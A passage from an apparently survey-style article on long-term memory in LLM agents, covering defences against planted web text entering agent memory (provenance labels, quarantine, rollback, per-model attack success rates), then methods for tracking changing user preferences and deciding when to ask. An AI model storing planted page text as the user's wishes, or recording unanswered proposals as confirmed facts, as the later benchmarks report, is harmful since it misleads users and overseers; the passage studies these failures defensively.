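Next, the software refuses to create a lasting entry about the user from page text alone. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) says the central security question about writing to memory is whether the system checks who is entitled to make an entry or lets outside content in as if the user had endorsed it. The rule excludes very little useful information about preferences, because a travel blog isn't evidence of what this user likes. Bu and colleagues argue that existing provenance defences miss their attack, but the posts it used carried correct labels, so this rule should stop the attack if software outside the model enforces the rule.

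Some page text, such as a hotel's new check-in time, is still worth keeping for a while. The agent can put it in quarantine, a separate store of notes. It may mention these notes, along with their source, but may not act on them. The notes expire after a set period, and the agent never merges them with what the user has said.

If the agent needs a quarantined detail to act, it shows the user the detail and its source and asks for confirmation. Louck's design accepts either the user's approval of that one action or agreement between two independent trusted sources. Two copies of the same web page don't count as independent sources. Once the user confirms a detail, it can move into the main record as the user's own statement.

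Finally, when a source turns out to be bad, the agent rolls back every entry that came from it, including summaries. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested this by retracting all the planted documents at the end of each run. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the planted items that the agents had saved remained, because their notes recorded no source. With labels, none remained. Rollback may also remove useful entries. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes planted memories as deeply entangled with harmless ones. Motwani's labels covered whole sessions, so retracting a planted document would also remove true facts that the agent noted in the same session.

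### What the defences cost

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that the rate of successful attacks does not show whether a defence blocks too much or how useful the agent remains. A defence that blocked every memory, for example, would have a perfect record against attacks. Motwani therefore measured both resistance to attacks and usefulness, with six current models acting as an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions. The assistant had to remember payment accounts and contacts, some supplied by the user and some found in outside documents. Motwani compared an agent with no defence, one that could see provenance labels, and one whose software also enforced them.

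In the table, "attacks" is the percentage of planted items that later caused a wrong action. "Tasks" is measured without any attacks and is the percentage of requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user.

| Model | Attacks: no defence | Attacks: labels shown | Attacks: labels enforced | Tasks: no defence | Tasks: labels shown | Tasks: labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
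| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 | 100 | 93 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 | 95 | 82 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 | 98 | 90 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 89 | 75 | 86 |

Four of the models largely respected a label once they could see it, but Llama mostly ignored it. Developers who switch models can't be sure in advance whether the new one will respect labels, which is a good argument for enforcement. With enforcement, attacks succeeded against Llama only when a simulated user approved them. That user approved one bad request in ten. When the user approved half of them, the attack success rate rose to 15%.

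All six models ended up at 86% because of how Motwani built the test. It contained 15 legitimate facts from outside documents, and each required one exchange with the user the first time the agent needed it. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of outside facts, not the number of requests. A preference record should need fewer exchanges, since most of what belongs there comes from the user. But real users won't always know the right answer, as Motwani's simulated user did.

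At least among the cautious models, agents bothered the user more when labels were not enforced than when they were. When the software merged the user's own statement with a page's claim, the combined entry became untrusted and eventually expired, so the agent asked again. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consulted the user 130 times, including 55 times about something the user had already told it.

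Louck reports no loss of usefulness from a similar design. The disagreement with Motwani seems to be mostly about what counts as a loss. Louck's design also sends some legitimate actions to the user for a one-time confirmation, which Motwani counts as a loss.

Other defences can do hidden damage. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four of them on ordinary conversations with no attacker, and found no detectable loss of accuracy and at most 4.5% more text for the model to process. But one filter, which judged each memory as the agent retrieved it, withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. In a blind check of 50 memories it had dropped, 48 of the removals were unjustified. (Bhowmik's provenance check never fired, because the system treated every line as the user's, so the study gives no estimate of what provenance costs.)

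Provenance rules also block accurate information. In the demonstration in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, the defended agent rejected a legitimate correction because it came from the web, and so gave a wrong answer where an undefended agent was right. A browser agent with the same rule might keep looking for rooms at a closed hotel because it rejected the web page announcing the closure.

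### Pressure on the user

The remaining case is a page that works on the user and leaves the agent alone. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the user wants sea-view rooms enough to pay extra for them. On a plain page, a user who wants one books it 80% of the time, and a user who doesn't books it 10% of the time. The user books one. By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief rises to

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 77%

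Now suppose the page shows a countdown timer, under which even a user who doesn't want the room books it 60% of the time. The same booking now raises the belief only to

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 36%

The gap widens with repetition. After three such bookings on unrelated trips, an agent that ignored the timers would put the probability that the user wants sea views at more than 99%, while one that took them into account would put it at about 50%.

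Provenance labels can't stop the agent from misjudging how strongly a booking shows a preference when a timer pressured the user into making it. The label "user's act" is correct, because the user did make the booking. Quarantine doesn't apply, because nothing came from an untrusted source, and rollback has no false entry to remove. Asking the user to confirm while the timer is running doesn't help much, because they will say yes under the same pressure.

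To judge that strength, the agent needs to log the act along with the conditions on the page, such as the timer, the preselected box, and the banner about the last room. It also needs an estimate of how well such tactics work. The 60% above is an invented figure. If the timer raised unwanted bookings to only 20%, the belief would be 63% instead of 36%.

Experiments with real shoppers can help with such estimates. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), by Salvi and colleagues, tested how far a chatbot can steer people towards sponsored products. According to a summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), the study included two experiments in which 2,012 people chose e-books. Participants chose randomly sponsored books substantially more often when the chatbot actively persuaded them than when the books were placed in ordinary search results.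 Yet when offered a dollar in exchange for their book, those in the persuasion condition were not significantly less willing to keep it. Perhaps the books were about equally good, or the measure was too coarse to show regret. Either way, an agent shouldn't treat a kept purchase as proof that the user would have chosen it without persuasion.

The user's next choice without the pressure is better evidence. A second sea-view booking on a plain page would raise the agent's belief from 36% to 82%, while passing one up would lower it from 36% to 11%. The agent could create such a choice by showing the user the rooms without the timer, but if the timer is accurate, a user who takes a day to think may lose the last room.

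## Telling lasting preferences from passing ones

Suppose the user personally picked all three expensive hotels, on plain pages, from lists that also included cheap rooms. The agent can then infer with fair confidence that the user wanted a $280 room each time, but the record doesn't show whether the user will want one next month, when the agent next reads it.

Agents can approach this with running averages that forget at different speeds, with change-point detection, or by tying each preference to a context.

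### Fast and slow averages

Score each booking x_t as 1 if it is expensive and 0 if it is cheap. An exponential running average then updates as

s_t = (1 − α)·s_{t−1} + α·x_t

The rate α is the weight given to the newest booking. If the average starts at zero and the user books three expensive hotels in a row, it rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875 with α = 0.5, but reaches only 0.14 with α = 0.05. The user appears to book expensive hotels nearly always by the fast average but hardly ever by the slow one.

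An agent can keep both averages, using the fast one for this week's search and the slow one for the long-term entry. A wide gap between them shows that something has changed recently. If the cause was the sister's wedding, the gap closes by itself. After three cheap bookings, the fast average is back at 0.11 and the slow one is at 0.12.

The slow average is too slow to detect a lasting change in preference. It passes 0.5 only after 14 expensive bookings in a row, which takes over a year for someone who books once a month.

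Language-model agents already use versions of this. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) combines an exponential average with a plain average over a window of recent turns to track preferences such as answer length and formality. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) keeps one profile across all sessions and a second that starts from zero in each session and fades within it. Resetting the second profile suits conversation better than travel, because people often plan a trip over several sessions. An agent that did this would lose track, partway through the planning, of the user's willingness to spend more on that trip.

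Memory can also fade with the calendar. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, multiply the agent's confidence in an entry by

exp(−γ·(t − t_0))

where t_0 is the last time any evidence supported the entry. The rate γ is 0.01 per day for stable preferences, 0.1 for those tied to a project or setting, and 0.5 for passing goals. Confidence therefore halves in about 69 days, 7 days and a day and a half. A learned factor adjusts the result, but the three rates are fixed. When Hossain and colleagues let the system learn the rates along with everything else, they collapsed towards a single value, and the system followed fewer genuine changes of preference.

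These rates would be too fast for holiday preferences. At 0.01 per day, confidence falls below 3% after a year without evidence, so by next July the agent would have almost forgotten how the user likes to spend the summer. But booking no beach hotels in winter isn't evidence that the user has stopped liking them. It would probably be better to lower confidence in an entry only when the user has had a chance to act on it and hasn't.

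### Detecting a change

A running average treats every change as gradual. Change-point detection instead assumes that a preference stays put until some moment when it switches, and estimates the probability that the switch has happened. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, give a general rule for updating beliefs about a user who may be changing. For a limited set of possible user states θ, it reads

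b_t(θ) ∝ P(o_t | θ) · Σ_θ′ P(θ | θ′)·b_{t−1}(θ′)

Here b_t(θ) is the agent's probability that the user is in state θ at turn t, and o_t is what the agent observes. The sum allows for a change in the user's state since the last turn, and the rest is Bayes' rule, as for a single booking.

Suppose a user is in one of two states, "cheap" or "upmarket", with a 2% chance of switching before each booking. A user in the upmarket state books an expensive hotel 90% of the time, and one in the cheap state 10% of the time. The agent starts by assigning a 100% probability to the cheap state. One expensive booking raises the probability of the upmarket state to 16%, a second to 65% and a third to 94%.

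Working systems usually replace the arithmetic with a language model's judgement. *TRANSMEM* (2026) describes a memory that collects messages that mention unfamiliar things within a familiar topic. It waits until it has several, and then a language model compares them with older facts and decides whether a preference has shifted. Waiting keeps a single odd remark from changing the record.

Hossain and colleagues trained a model to choose among six responses to a surprising statement: keep the old entry, add a new one, narrow the old one to a particular setting, replace it, hold the statement back until more evidence arrives, or ask the user. They call this a learned alternative to Bayesian change-point detection, for which they cite Adams and MacKay (2007). In their simulated conversations, a memory that favoured recent statements followed 85.7% of genuine changes. It also wrongly accepted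 41.2% of false changes, where the user was being sarcastic, had made a typo or had given only weak evidence. The trained model followed only slightly fewer genuine changes (83.5%) and accepted far fewer false ones (8.9%). Its training and test conversations came from the same generator, which probably inflated its scores.

But waiting for more evidence doesn't solve the hotel problem. Three bookings for one wedding satisfy a rule that requires three, just as three unrelated bookings do. The 94% in the example is high because the model includes only two explanations, neither of which is a wedding.

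### Adding the trip as an explanation

The remedy is to include the special trip as an explanation of its own. Before seeing any expensive bookings, suppose the agent gives a lasting change a probability of 0.1, one special trip 0.3 and no change 0.6. (The three visits for the wedding count as one trip.) During the trip, both a lasting change and a special trip predict an expensive booking with probability 0.9. If nothing has changed, the probability is 0.1. After three expensive bookings, the probability of a lasting change is

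0.1 × 0.9³ / (0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.6 × 0.1³) = 0.0729 / 0.2922 ≈ 25%

The bookings make "no change" extremely unlikely, but a special trip is still three times as likely as a lasting change, as it was at the start.

Now the wedding is over and the user books another expensive room, for an ordinary weekend. A lasting change still predicts this with probability 0.9, but the trip explanation now predicts it with only 0.1:

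0.0729 × 0.9 / (0.0729 × 0.9 + 0.2187 × 0.1 + 0.0006 × 0.1) = 0.0656 / 0.0875 ≈ 75%

| What the agent has seen | Lasting change | Special trip | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Three expensive bookings on the trip | 25% | 75% | 0.2% |
| The same, then an expensive booking afterwards | 75% | 25% | 0.1% |
| The same, then a cheap booking afterwards | 4% | 96% | 0.3% |

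Even after ten expensive bookings on the trip, the probability of a lasting change would still be 25%. Each booking multiplies the weight of both explanations by 0.9, so their ratio stays the same. Telling a lasting preference from a passing one therefore requires evidence from a different situation rather than more repetition within the same one. In this example, a single booking outside the trip is enough to triple the probability of a lasting change or bring it close to zero.

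The calculation depends on knowing which bookings belong together. Destinations, dates and the user's calendar all help the agent group them. If it took the third wedding visit for an unrelated trip, it would reach a probability of about 75% for a lasting change one booking too early. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. For someone who rarely takes special trips, the agent might start with 0.05 for a special trip and 0.85 for "no change". The same three bookings would then make a lasting change 66% likely.

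At 25%, the agent has no good reason to rewrite the entry "prefers cheap hotels", but it should stop hiding rooms above $100. Showing both cheap and expensive rooms lets the user find what they want if the change is lasting, and makes their next booking better evidence of which they prefer.

### Preferences that depend on context

The methods above try to detect when a user changed. But a traveller who always pays more when with family hasn't changed; their spending depends on context. The choice model can represent this by replacing the value of an option, v_θ(i), with v_θ(i, c), where c is the context.

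Most contexts come with few examples, so the agent has to borrow from what it knows about the user in general. For price, a simple estimate is

p_c = p + n_c / (n_c + k) · (x_c − p)

where p is what the user typically pays, x_c is the average price paid in context c, and n_c is the number of bookings in that context. The constant k sets how many bookings it takes for the context to count as much as the general habit. Say the user typically pays $90 and has made three bookings for family events at $280. With k = 3, the estimate for the next family event is 90 + 0.5 × 190 = $185. After nine such bookings it would be about $233. For a weekend alone it stays at $90 throughout.

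The difficult part is choosing the contexts. An entry about "my sister's wedding" is harmless but useless, because the wedding will never come up again. "Travel" is so broad that it brings back the original problem. "Family celebrations" seems about right, though three bookings for one wedding are weak evidence about celebrations in general. The agent can also mistake a lasting change for a series of exceptions. If it has noted that the user pays more for family visits, work trips and now weekends, the general entry is probably out of date.

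An agent that keeps notes can store context in words. Each entry in Lu and colleagues' HabitusMem has four fields: the claim, its evidence, its scope and its status. An entry for an oat milk order with the scope "this delivery only" keeps the exact quantity without influencing later orders. The status is "active", "superseded" if a later preference has replaced the entry, or "retracted" if the user asked the assistant to stop using it, even though the preference may still be true. A trained language model writes the entries. The update rule above guided the design, but the system doesn't calculate probabilities.

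Even when a user still holds a preference, models often apply it in situations where it doesn't fit. *PairPref* (2026) tested eight models on 1,227 pairs of situations. Each pair kept the user's preference and request the same but changed the situation in a way that called for a different response. When the models wrote their own answers, both answers were appropriate in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. In 71% to 92% of pairs, the model applied the preference in both situations.

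*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found much the same when assistants communicated with third parties on a user's behalf, where social or institutional norms can make a personal preference inappropriate. The models that followed preferences most faithfully also misapplied them most, and neither reasoning nor instructions to be selective fully solved the problem. A booking agent with this weakness would book the user's parents into a hostel because the user likes hostels. It may therefore be safer for the software to check each entry's scope and pass on only those that fit the task, much as it enforces provenance labels.

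### How much evidence is enough

Some systems set a fixed threshold for calling a preference long-term. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built profiles of 200 users from over a million social-media events. Each explicit sign of a preference, such as a like or a save, adds one point to its score, and each implicit sign, such as lingering on a post, adds half a point. To enter the profile as long-term, a preference needs 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, which taken literally means 20 likes or 100 lingering views. A short-term intent needs only 3 points, since it has less time to build up support.

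Jiang and colleagues chose these numbers by trial on their own data, in which users averaged over 4,000 events each in 30 days. Someone who books six hotels a year would take more than three years to reach the threshold of 20. A raw count also seems to be the wrong measure, because 20 likes in one evening of cruise planning would pass it. A browser agent would do better to count the separate occasions when a preference appeared.

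In the same data, Jiang and colleagues followed 1,554 sustained interests. Users kept returning to 77% of them, 13% faded, 8% were emerging, and 1% were short bursts. On these figures, an agent that expected established interests to continue would usually be right. But the data cover only 30 days, so they can't show that an interest lasts for months. For privacy, each "user" is also a resampled mixture of about ten people with similar interests, which may smooth out individual changes. And selecting sustained interests probably excluded most short bursts, so passing preferences are likely to be much more common than 1%.

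Assistants often keep using a passing preference after it has ended. In one of the benchmark's tests, a short-term intent such as planning a cruise had expired before the user asked a new question. GPT-5.5 still relied on the outdated preference 25.7% of the time when it worked from a profile it had written itself. Coding agents that searched through the user's files relied on it 37% to 40% of the time, and GPT-5.5 using the memory product Mem0 did so 51.4% of the time. Mem0 stores short dated facts and retrieves those closest to the question, and a fact about cruises matches a question about holidays whether or not the cruise is over. Agents could probably avoid many of these errors by adding an end date when they write an entry, at least for trips and events whose dates they know.

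### Life events

A new job or a new baby can change what someone wants before the change shows in their bookings. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) measured how often preferences change around such events and tested whether language models detect the changes.

For the first part, 160 people completed seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey they described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated them on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later they rated the same six again. Li and colleagues counted an experience as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 experiences that took place or were under way, 17.5% met this criterion (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%).

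The result falls from 69.6% to 6.6% when the cut-off rises from a one-point move to a four-point move. Li and colleagues report no comparison with periods in which the planned event fell through, so some of the movement may only reflect people filling in rating scales inconsistently. The participants had picked preferences they expected to be affected. All but one were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Most importantly for an agent, two weeks is too short to tell a lasting change from a passing one. The researchers kept surveying participants about the same preferences, so the published data could help to distinguish the two.

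Li and colleagues used these results to simulate 360 users, each with six months of conversations. When a life event changes a simulated user's preferences, the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice. The benchmark has 4,245 questions, 59% of which concern a preference that has changed. Each question has five possible replies. If the user expressed the old preference in earlier conversations, one of the wrong replies fits it.

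The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. This is possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without seeing the history.

The headline scores are therefore weak evidence about preference change in particular. On average, the models got 27.9% right when the preference had stayed the same and 25.1% when it had changed, a gap of 2.7 points before rounding. When they answered wrongly after a change, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. All 25 models were above 25%. The rate was 38.2% on questions generated by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% and 24.6% on those from the other two generators, so the writing style of the conversations may explain part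 of the effect. The accuracy gap was similar for all three generators.

The clearest evidence comes from a smaller test of two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences. The models received only the relevant conversations, so they didn't have to search for them.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
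| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Notes the model had written from the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Adding one sentence that said the preference had changed and gave the new value raised one model's score by 22 points and the other's by 11. A paraphrase that didn't name the value worked almost as well, so the models weren't just matching words. The models have trouble working out what the event implies, which people can often do. When three annotators were shown the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions.

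Searching the history doesn't replace inferring how a life event changed a user's preferences. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than a random draw would have. A user who talks about a promotion doesn't mention hotels, so a search for hotel preferences misses that conversation. Notes made the results worse, although the models were instructed to record any preference that had changed and why. If the model doesn't infer the change when it writes the note, a model that reads the note later has even less evidence to infer it from.

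A browser agent could use life events to adjust its expectations. In the change-point example, one expensive booking raised the probability of a switch from 2% to 16%. If the agent knows that the user has just started a better-paid job, it might start from 15% instead, the rate Li and colleagues use in their simulation, and the same booking would then raise the probability to 61%. The agent has to consider the kind of event, because a promotion makes a lasting change more likely, while a sister's wedding mainly makes a special trip more likely. It may often be simpler to ask the user, since one stated sentence helps so much.

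### Keeping facts and replacing them

Once the agent concludes that a preference has changed, it has to drop the old one from its memory. *DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this separately from the ability to retain what is still true. It simulates 15 months of activity in 16 apps for ten invented users. Facts such as a job or a gym membership change abruptly, habits adapt and sometimes revert (morning runs stop after the marathon), and preferences mostly drift. The users don't state their preferences directly, so the memory system has to infer them from the users' actions.

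The table shows how well four memory systems reported preferences that had just changed.

| Memory system | What it does with new information | After 6 months | After 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | Adds it as a separate fact | 88% | 63% |
| Plain retrieval | Adds it as a separate passage | 85% | 59% |
| SimpleMem | Merges it with related memories | 89% | 47% |
| A-Mem | Revises existing notes | 89% | 39% |

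All four systems adopt a new preference well while the history is short. As it grows, the systems that merge or revise do much worse. Xie and colleagues attribute this to merging, which makes the old preference hard to distinguish from the new one. If an agent merges "prefers cheap hotels" and three $280 bookings into "likes good value in a range of hotels", nobody can tell what changed or when.

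Building on old notes also helps when a preference hasn't changed. A-Mem links each new occurrence of a routine to the notes about earlier ones, which makes the routine easier to find, and by the end it was the best of the tested systems at retaining habits. No system was best at both retaining habits and tracking changes. Merging can also erase a preference that still holds. One simulated user liked in-depth white papers and webinars, but the only evidence was a single email. SimpleMem reported this preference correctly for nine months. By month 15, many entries about workshops and cooking had crowded out the email, and its output described the user as a hands-on learner. The test had only ten simulated users, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the explanation is plausible and the differences are large.

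*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents act on preferences that change. Agents were given a series of delivery, shopping and travel tasks for 56 simulated users, who had over 2,000 preferences between them and gained, dropped or modified some between tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged about 50% when it could read the full history, 45% when it kept its own notes, and 43% when it searched stored records. Most models did worse with memory than with the full history, though some of the weakest did better. Scores also fell as the tasks went on. Chen and colleagues attribute part of this decline to repeated memory updates, which lose information and carry early mistakes forward.

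Better memory would fix only some of these failures. In VitaBench 2.0, the strongest groups of models still reached only 51% to 53% when Chen and colleagues gave them the true preferences. Agents often chose a popular or highly rated item instead of one that suited the user. This seems at odds with DynamicMem, where Xie and colleagues trace over 93% of failures to what the memory retrieved. The results probably differ because agents in DynamicMem have to supply a few details about the user, which is easy with the right evidence, while VitaBench 2.0 requires a complete order.

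A memory can keep old and new preferences distinct by recording the change itself. *TRANSMEM* stores the old preference, the new one, the reason for the change and the date from which the new one holds. If a user who liked short solo workouts joins a hiking group and comes to prefer long outings with others, a later search returns the whole change rather than two contradictory facts. On two benchmarks of personal memory, this system had the best overall score in every setting, by up to 4.84 points, though in one setting Mem0 did better on questions about how a preference had evolved.

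HabitusMem writes a new set of entries from the original history whenever the history or the request changes, so a mistake in one version doesn't carry over into the next. Lu and colleagues report that on VitaBench 2.0 it did better than the other memory systems they tried, and better than giving the agent the full history. However, the agent must keep the history and reread much of it each time.

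An agent working this way would leave "prefers hotels under $100" active and record the three $280 hotel bookings in a separate entry that applies only to the wedding and has an end date. If the user then books an expensive room for an ordinary weekend, and another for a work trip, the agent marks the old entry as superseded from that month but keeps it, since a user who later loses the well-paid job may want cheaper hotels again.

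## When to ask the user

The agent could ask whether the user now prefers better hotels, rather than wait for more bookings. In the HorizonBench test, both models did better when given one sentence stating the change. But questions interrupt people, and users' answers aren't always reliable, so the agent has to decide when a question is worth asking and how far to trust the reply.

### Questions before, corrections after

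A user can tell the agent about a preference at two moments: before it acts, by answering a question, or afterwards, by correcting a mistake. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, combine the two in a method called PAHF. The team, mostly at Meta and Princeton, describes a loop with three steps:

1. The agent searches its notes for preferences that bear on the request. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks a question and saves the answer.
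2. The agent acts on the request, the notes and any answer.
3. If the result is wrong, the user says so. A language model checks whether the correction contains anything personal. If it does, the software merges it into the most similar note or adds a new one.

In one example, a user's favourite drink has changed from herbal tea to coffee. The agent finds "herbal tea" in its notes, so it brings tea without asking and learns of the change only when the user corrects it.

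Liang and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose a user makes T requests, and at some random point their preference switches from option A to option B. The agent is confident in its notes, so it never asks, and it ignores corrections. It observes the same things no matter when the switch happens, so its choices can't depend on the timing. At request t, the switch has already happened with probability t/T, so A is wrong with probability t/T and B with probability 1 − t/T. The agent does best by choosing A for the first half of the requests and B for the second, but it still makes about T/4 errors on average, or 25 in 100 requests. An agent that updates its notes after the first error makes at most one error per switch, however many requests follow.

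The proof assumes that an agent with clear notes never asks. But halfway through the requests, there is an even chance that the preference has switched. An agent that allowed for drift would no longer be confident by then, and asking the user would reveal any change. With corrections, the agent doesn't need to guess when to check, but each one comes only after a mistake.

Asking the user before acting addresses a different problem, missing information. If the notes don't show whether a user wants breakfast, an agent that never asks will keep guessing wrong some of the time. Liang and colleagues show that asking k questions with m possible answers each reduces the chance of an error to at most 1/m^k, provided the user answers truthfully and each answer cuts that chance to at most 1/m of what it was. Two questions with three options each would reduce it to at most 1/9. If 20 of 100 requests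 are ambiguous and the user's preferences change twice, an agent that gets feedback both before and after acting would make at most about 2 + 20/9 ≈ 4 errors on average.

### A test with a change in the middle

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF in four phases. The agent first learned from scratch with feedback, then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the users' preferences, let the agent learn again from the same requests, and tested it a second time. In one set of tasks, a simulated robot fetched or put away objects for 40 users. In the other, a shopping agent chose one of three products, or none, for 20 users. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed correctly.

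| Agent | Robot, before the change | Robot, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

(One passage of the paper places the 67.9% and 70.5% after the change, but its results table lists them before it.)

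In the robot tasks, the agent that only asked questions fell from 54.1% to 35.7%, below the agent with no memory, because its notes were outdated. The agent using the full method barely declined, but the agent that learned only from corrections did almost as well. Asking first helped mainly by preventing mistakes while the agent was still learning. Unlike a wrong drink, which the user can send back, a wrong hotel booking may be impossible to cancel, so these early mistakes matter more for a browser agent.

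The shopping results support the argument less clearly. The agent that only asked questions improved after the change, though it stayed well behind the two that used corrections. It may have improved because its notes still had gaps that prompted it to ask, since each product had several features and the agent could ask only one question per task.

Both tests used simulated users. Language models answered the questions, and in the shopping tasks a fixed rule judged each purchase and named the feature that was wrong. The changes were also drastic, reversing or reshuffling all of a user's preferences. Someone who starts paying more for hotels probably keeps most of their other tastes, which gives the agent fewer errors to learn from. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF has no way to handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

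### What a question is worth

According to decision theory, an agent should ask when the expected improvement in its choice outweighs the burden of interrupting the user. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language models. The model estimates how likely each possible answer is and how much better its best action would be after hearing it. In tests that included flight booking and online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. One alternative was to ask whenever confidence fell below a threshold, which ignores how much is at stake. The researchers set the penalty for each question themselves, so the tests don't show how much real users mind being asked.

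This rule counts only the current task, although an answer may be useful for years. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, propose a method called Active Preference Acquisition, which values a question as

value = Σ_k (expected gain on future task k) − cost of asking

The penalty for asking includes the user's effort and the risk of disclosing personal information. In one example, asking for a seat preference has a penalty of 0.15, and knowing the preference adds 0.05 to the value of each flight booking. An agent that considers one booking at a time will never ask, even though the gain over four bookings is 0.20, which exceeds the penalty.

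The same calculation applies to the user with three expensive hotel bookings, assuming the earlier 25% chance of a lasting change. Suppose a question costs the user $1 in time and attention, a shortlist of the wrong kind of hotel costs $3 in extra searching, and a non-refundable booking of the wrong kind costs $60. If the agent doesn't ask, it assumes the user still wants cheap hotels.

| Situation | Expected saving | Value after the $1 cost |
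|---|---|---|
| One shortlist | 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 | −$0.25 |
| Four shortlists, and the answer stays true | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| Four shortlists, with a 20% chance before each later one that the answer has expired | $2.21 | $1.21 |
| One non-refundable booking | 0.25 × $60 = $15 | $14 |

The middle rows assume that the agent would otherwise learn nothing along the way. If the user would reject the first wrong shortlist and say why, the question saves only the first $0.75, and the agent should show the list without asking. Before a non-refundable booking it should ask even for a single trip. (Such a confirmation also protects against planted text.)

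Wang and colleagues tested their method on 180 simulated users, each with 27 attributes, about half of them unknown to the agent at the start. The net score is the total value of ten tasks minus the penalties for asking.

| Rule for asking | Questions per user | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 6.289 |
| Ask about everything | 13.5 | 4.918 |
| Count the current task only | 2.0 | 6.664 |
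| Count future tasks (the new method) | 3.7 | 6.755 |
| Perfect knowledge of the answers and future tasks | 2.1 | 7.058 |

Asking about everything was worse than never asking. The new method, which counts future tasks when deciding whether to ask, had only a small advantage over a rule that counts just the current task, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The advantage was clearer over 20 tasks, at 0.263 among the 120 users who had at least one preference worth asking about only because it would be used repeatedly. Such preferences made up 34.4% of those worth acquiring. The current-task rule acquired 5.1% of them, and the new method acquired 80.3%.

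A higher percentage isn't necessarily better, since the planner with perfect knowledge reached only 44.9%. The new method asks too many questions, since 39% of them brought no benefit within the ten tasks. The planner with perfect knowledge also never needed to ask about one of these preferences before the first task that used it. An agent can therefore take future trips into account and still wait to ask until a task involves the preference, when the question will also make more sense to the user.

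### Errors that nobody corrects

PAHF's limit of one error per change depends on the user correcting the first error. If the user corrects each error with probability r, the agent makes 1/r errors on average before it learns of the change, or four if the user corrects a quarter of them. Some errors are also hard to notice. For example, an agent that wrongly caps the price at $100 still shows a page of decent, cheap rooms.

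Serious errors may be especially easy to miss. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated ways an agent can mishandle a task, and they considered the more severe failures harder to notice. These ratings are impressions, but experiments support them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. Better displays help only partly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped 12 participants find errors faster, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the agent was right.

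People can even overlook a change to their own choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and then explain why. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and many praised the text they had turned down. They had little stake in these texts, so they would probably notice more often if the agent booked a hotel they had rejected.

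An agent that takes silence for agreement can record its own suggestion as the user's preference. If it asks "Shall I look for nicer hotels from now on?" and the user doesn't answer, it could store "wants nicer hotels". *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of conversations in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining sales pitches without asking. The user accepts in one conversation and moves on to something else in the other. The agent should later act on the arrangement if the user accepted it, and ask if they didn't. Across four memory systems and four models, agents got both right in at most 23% of pairs. In two complete agents, 86% to 100% of the unanswered proposals in memory were recorded as confirmed information or facts about the user.

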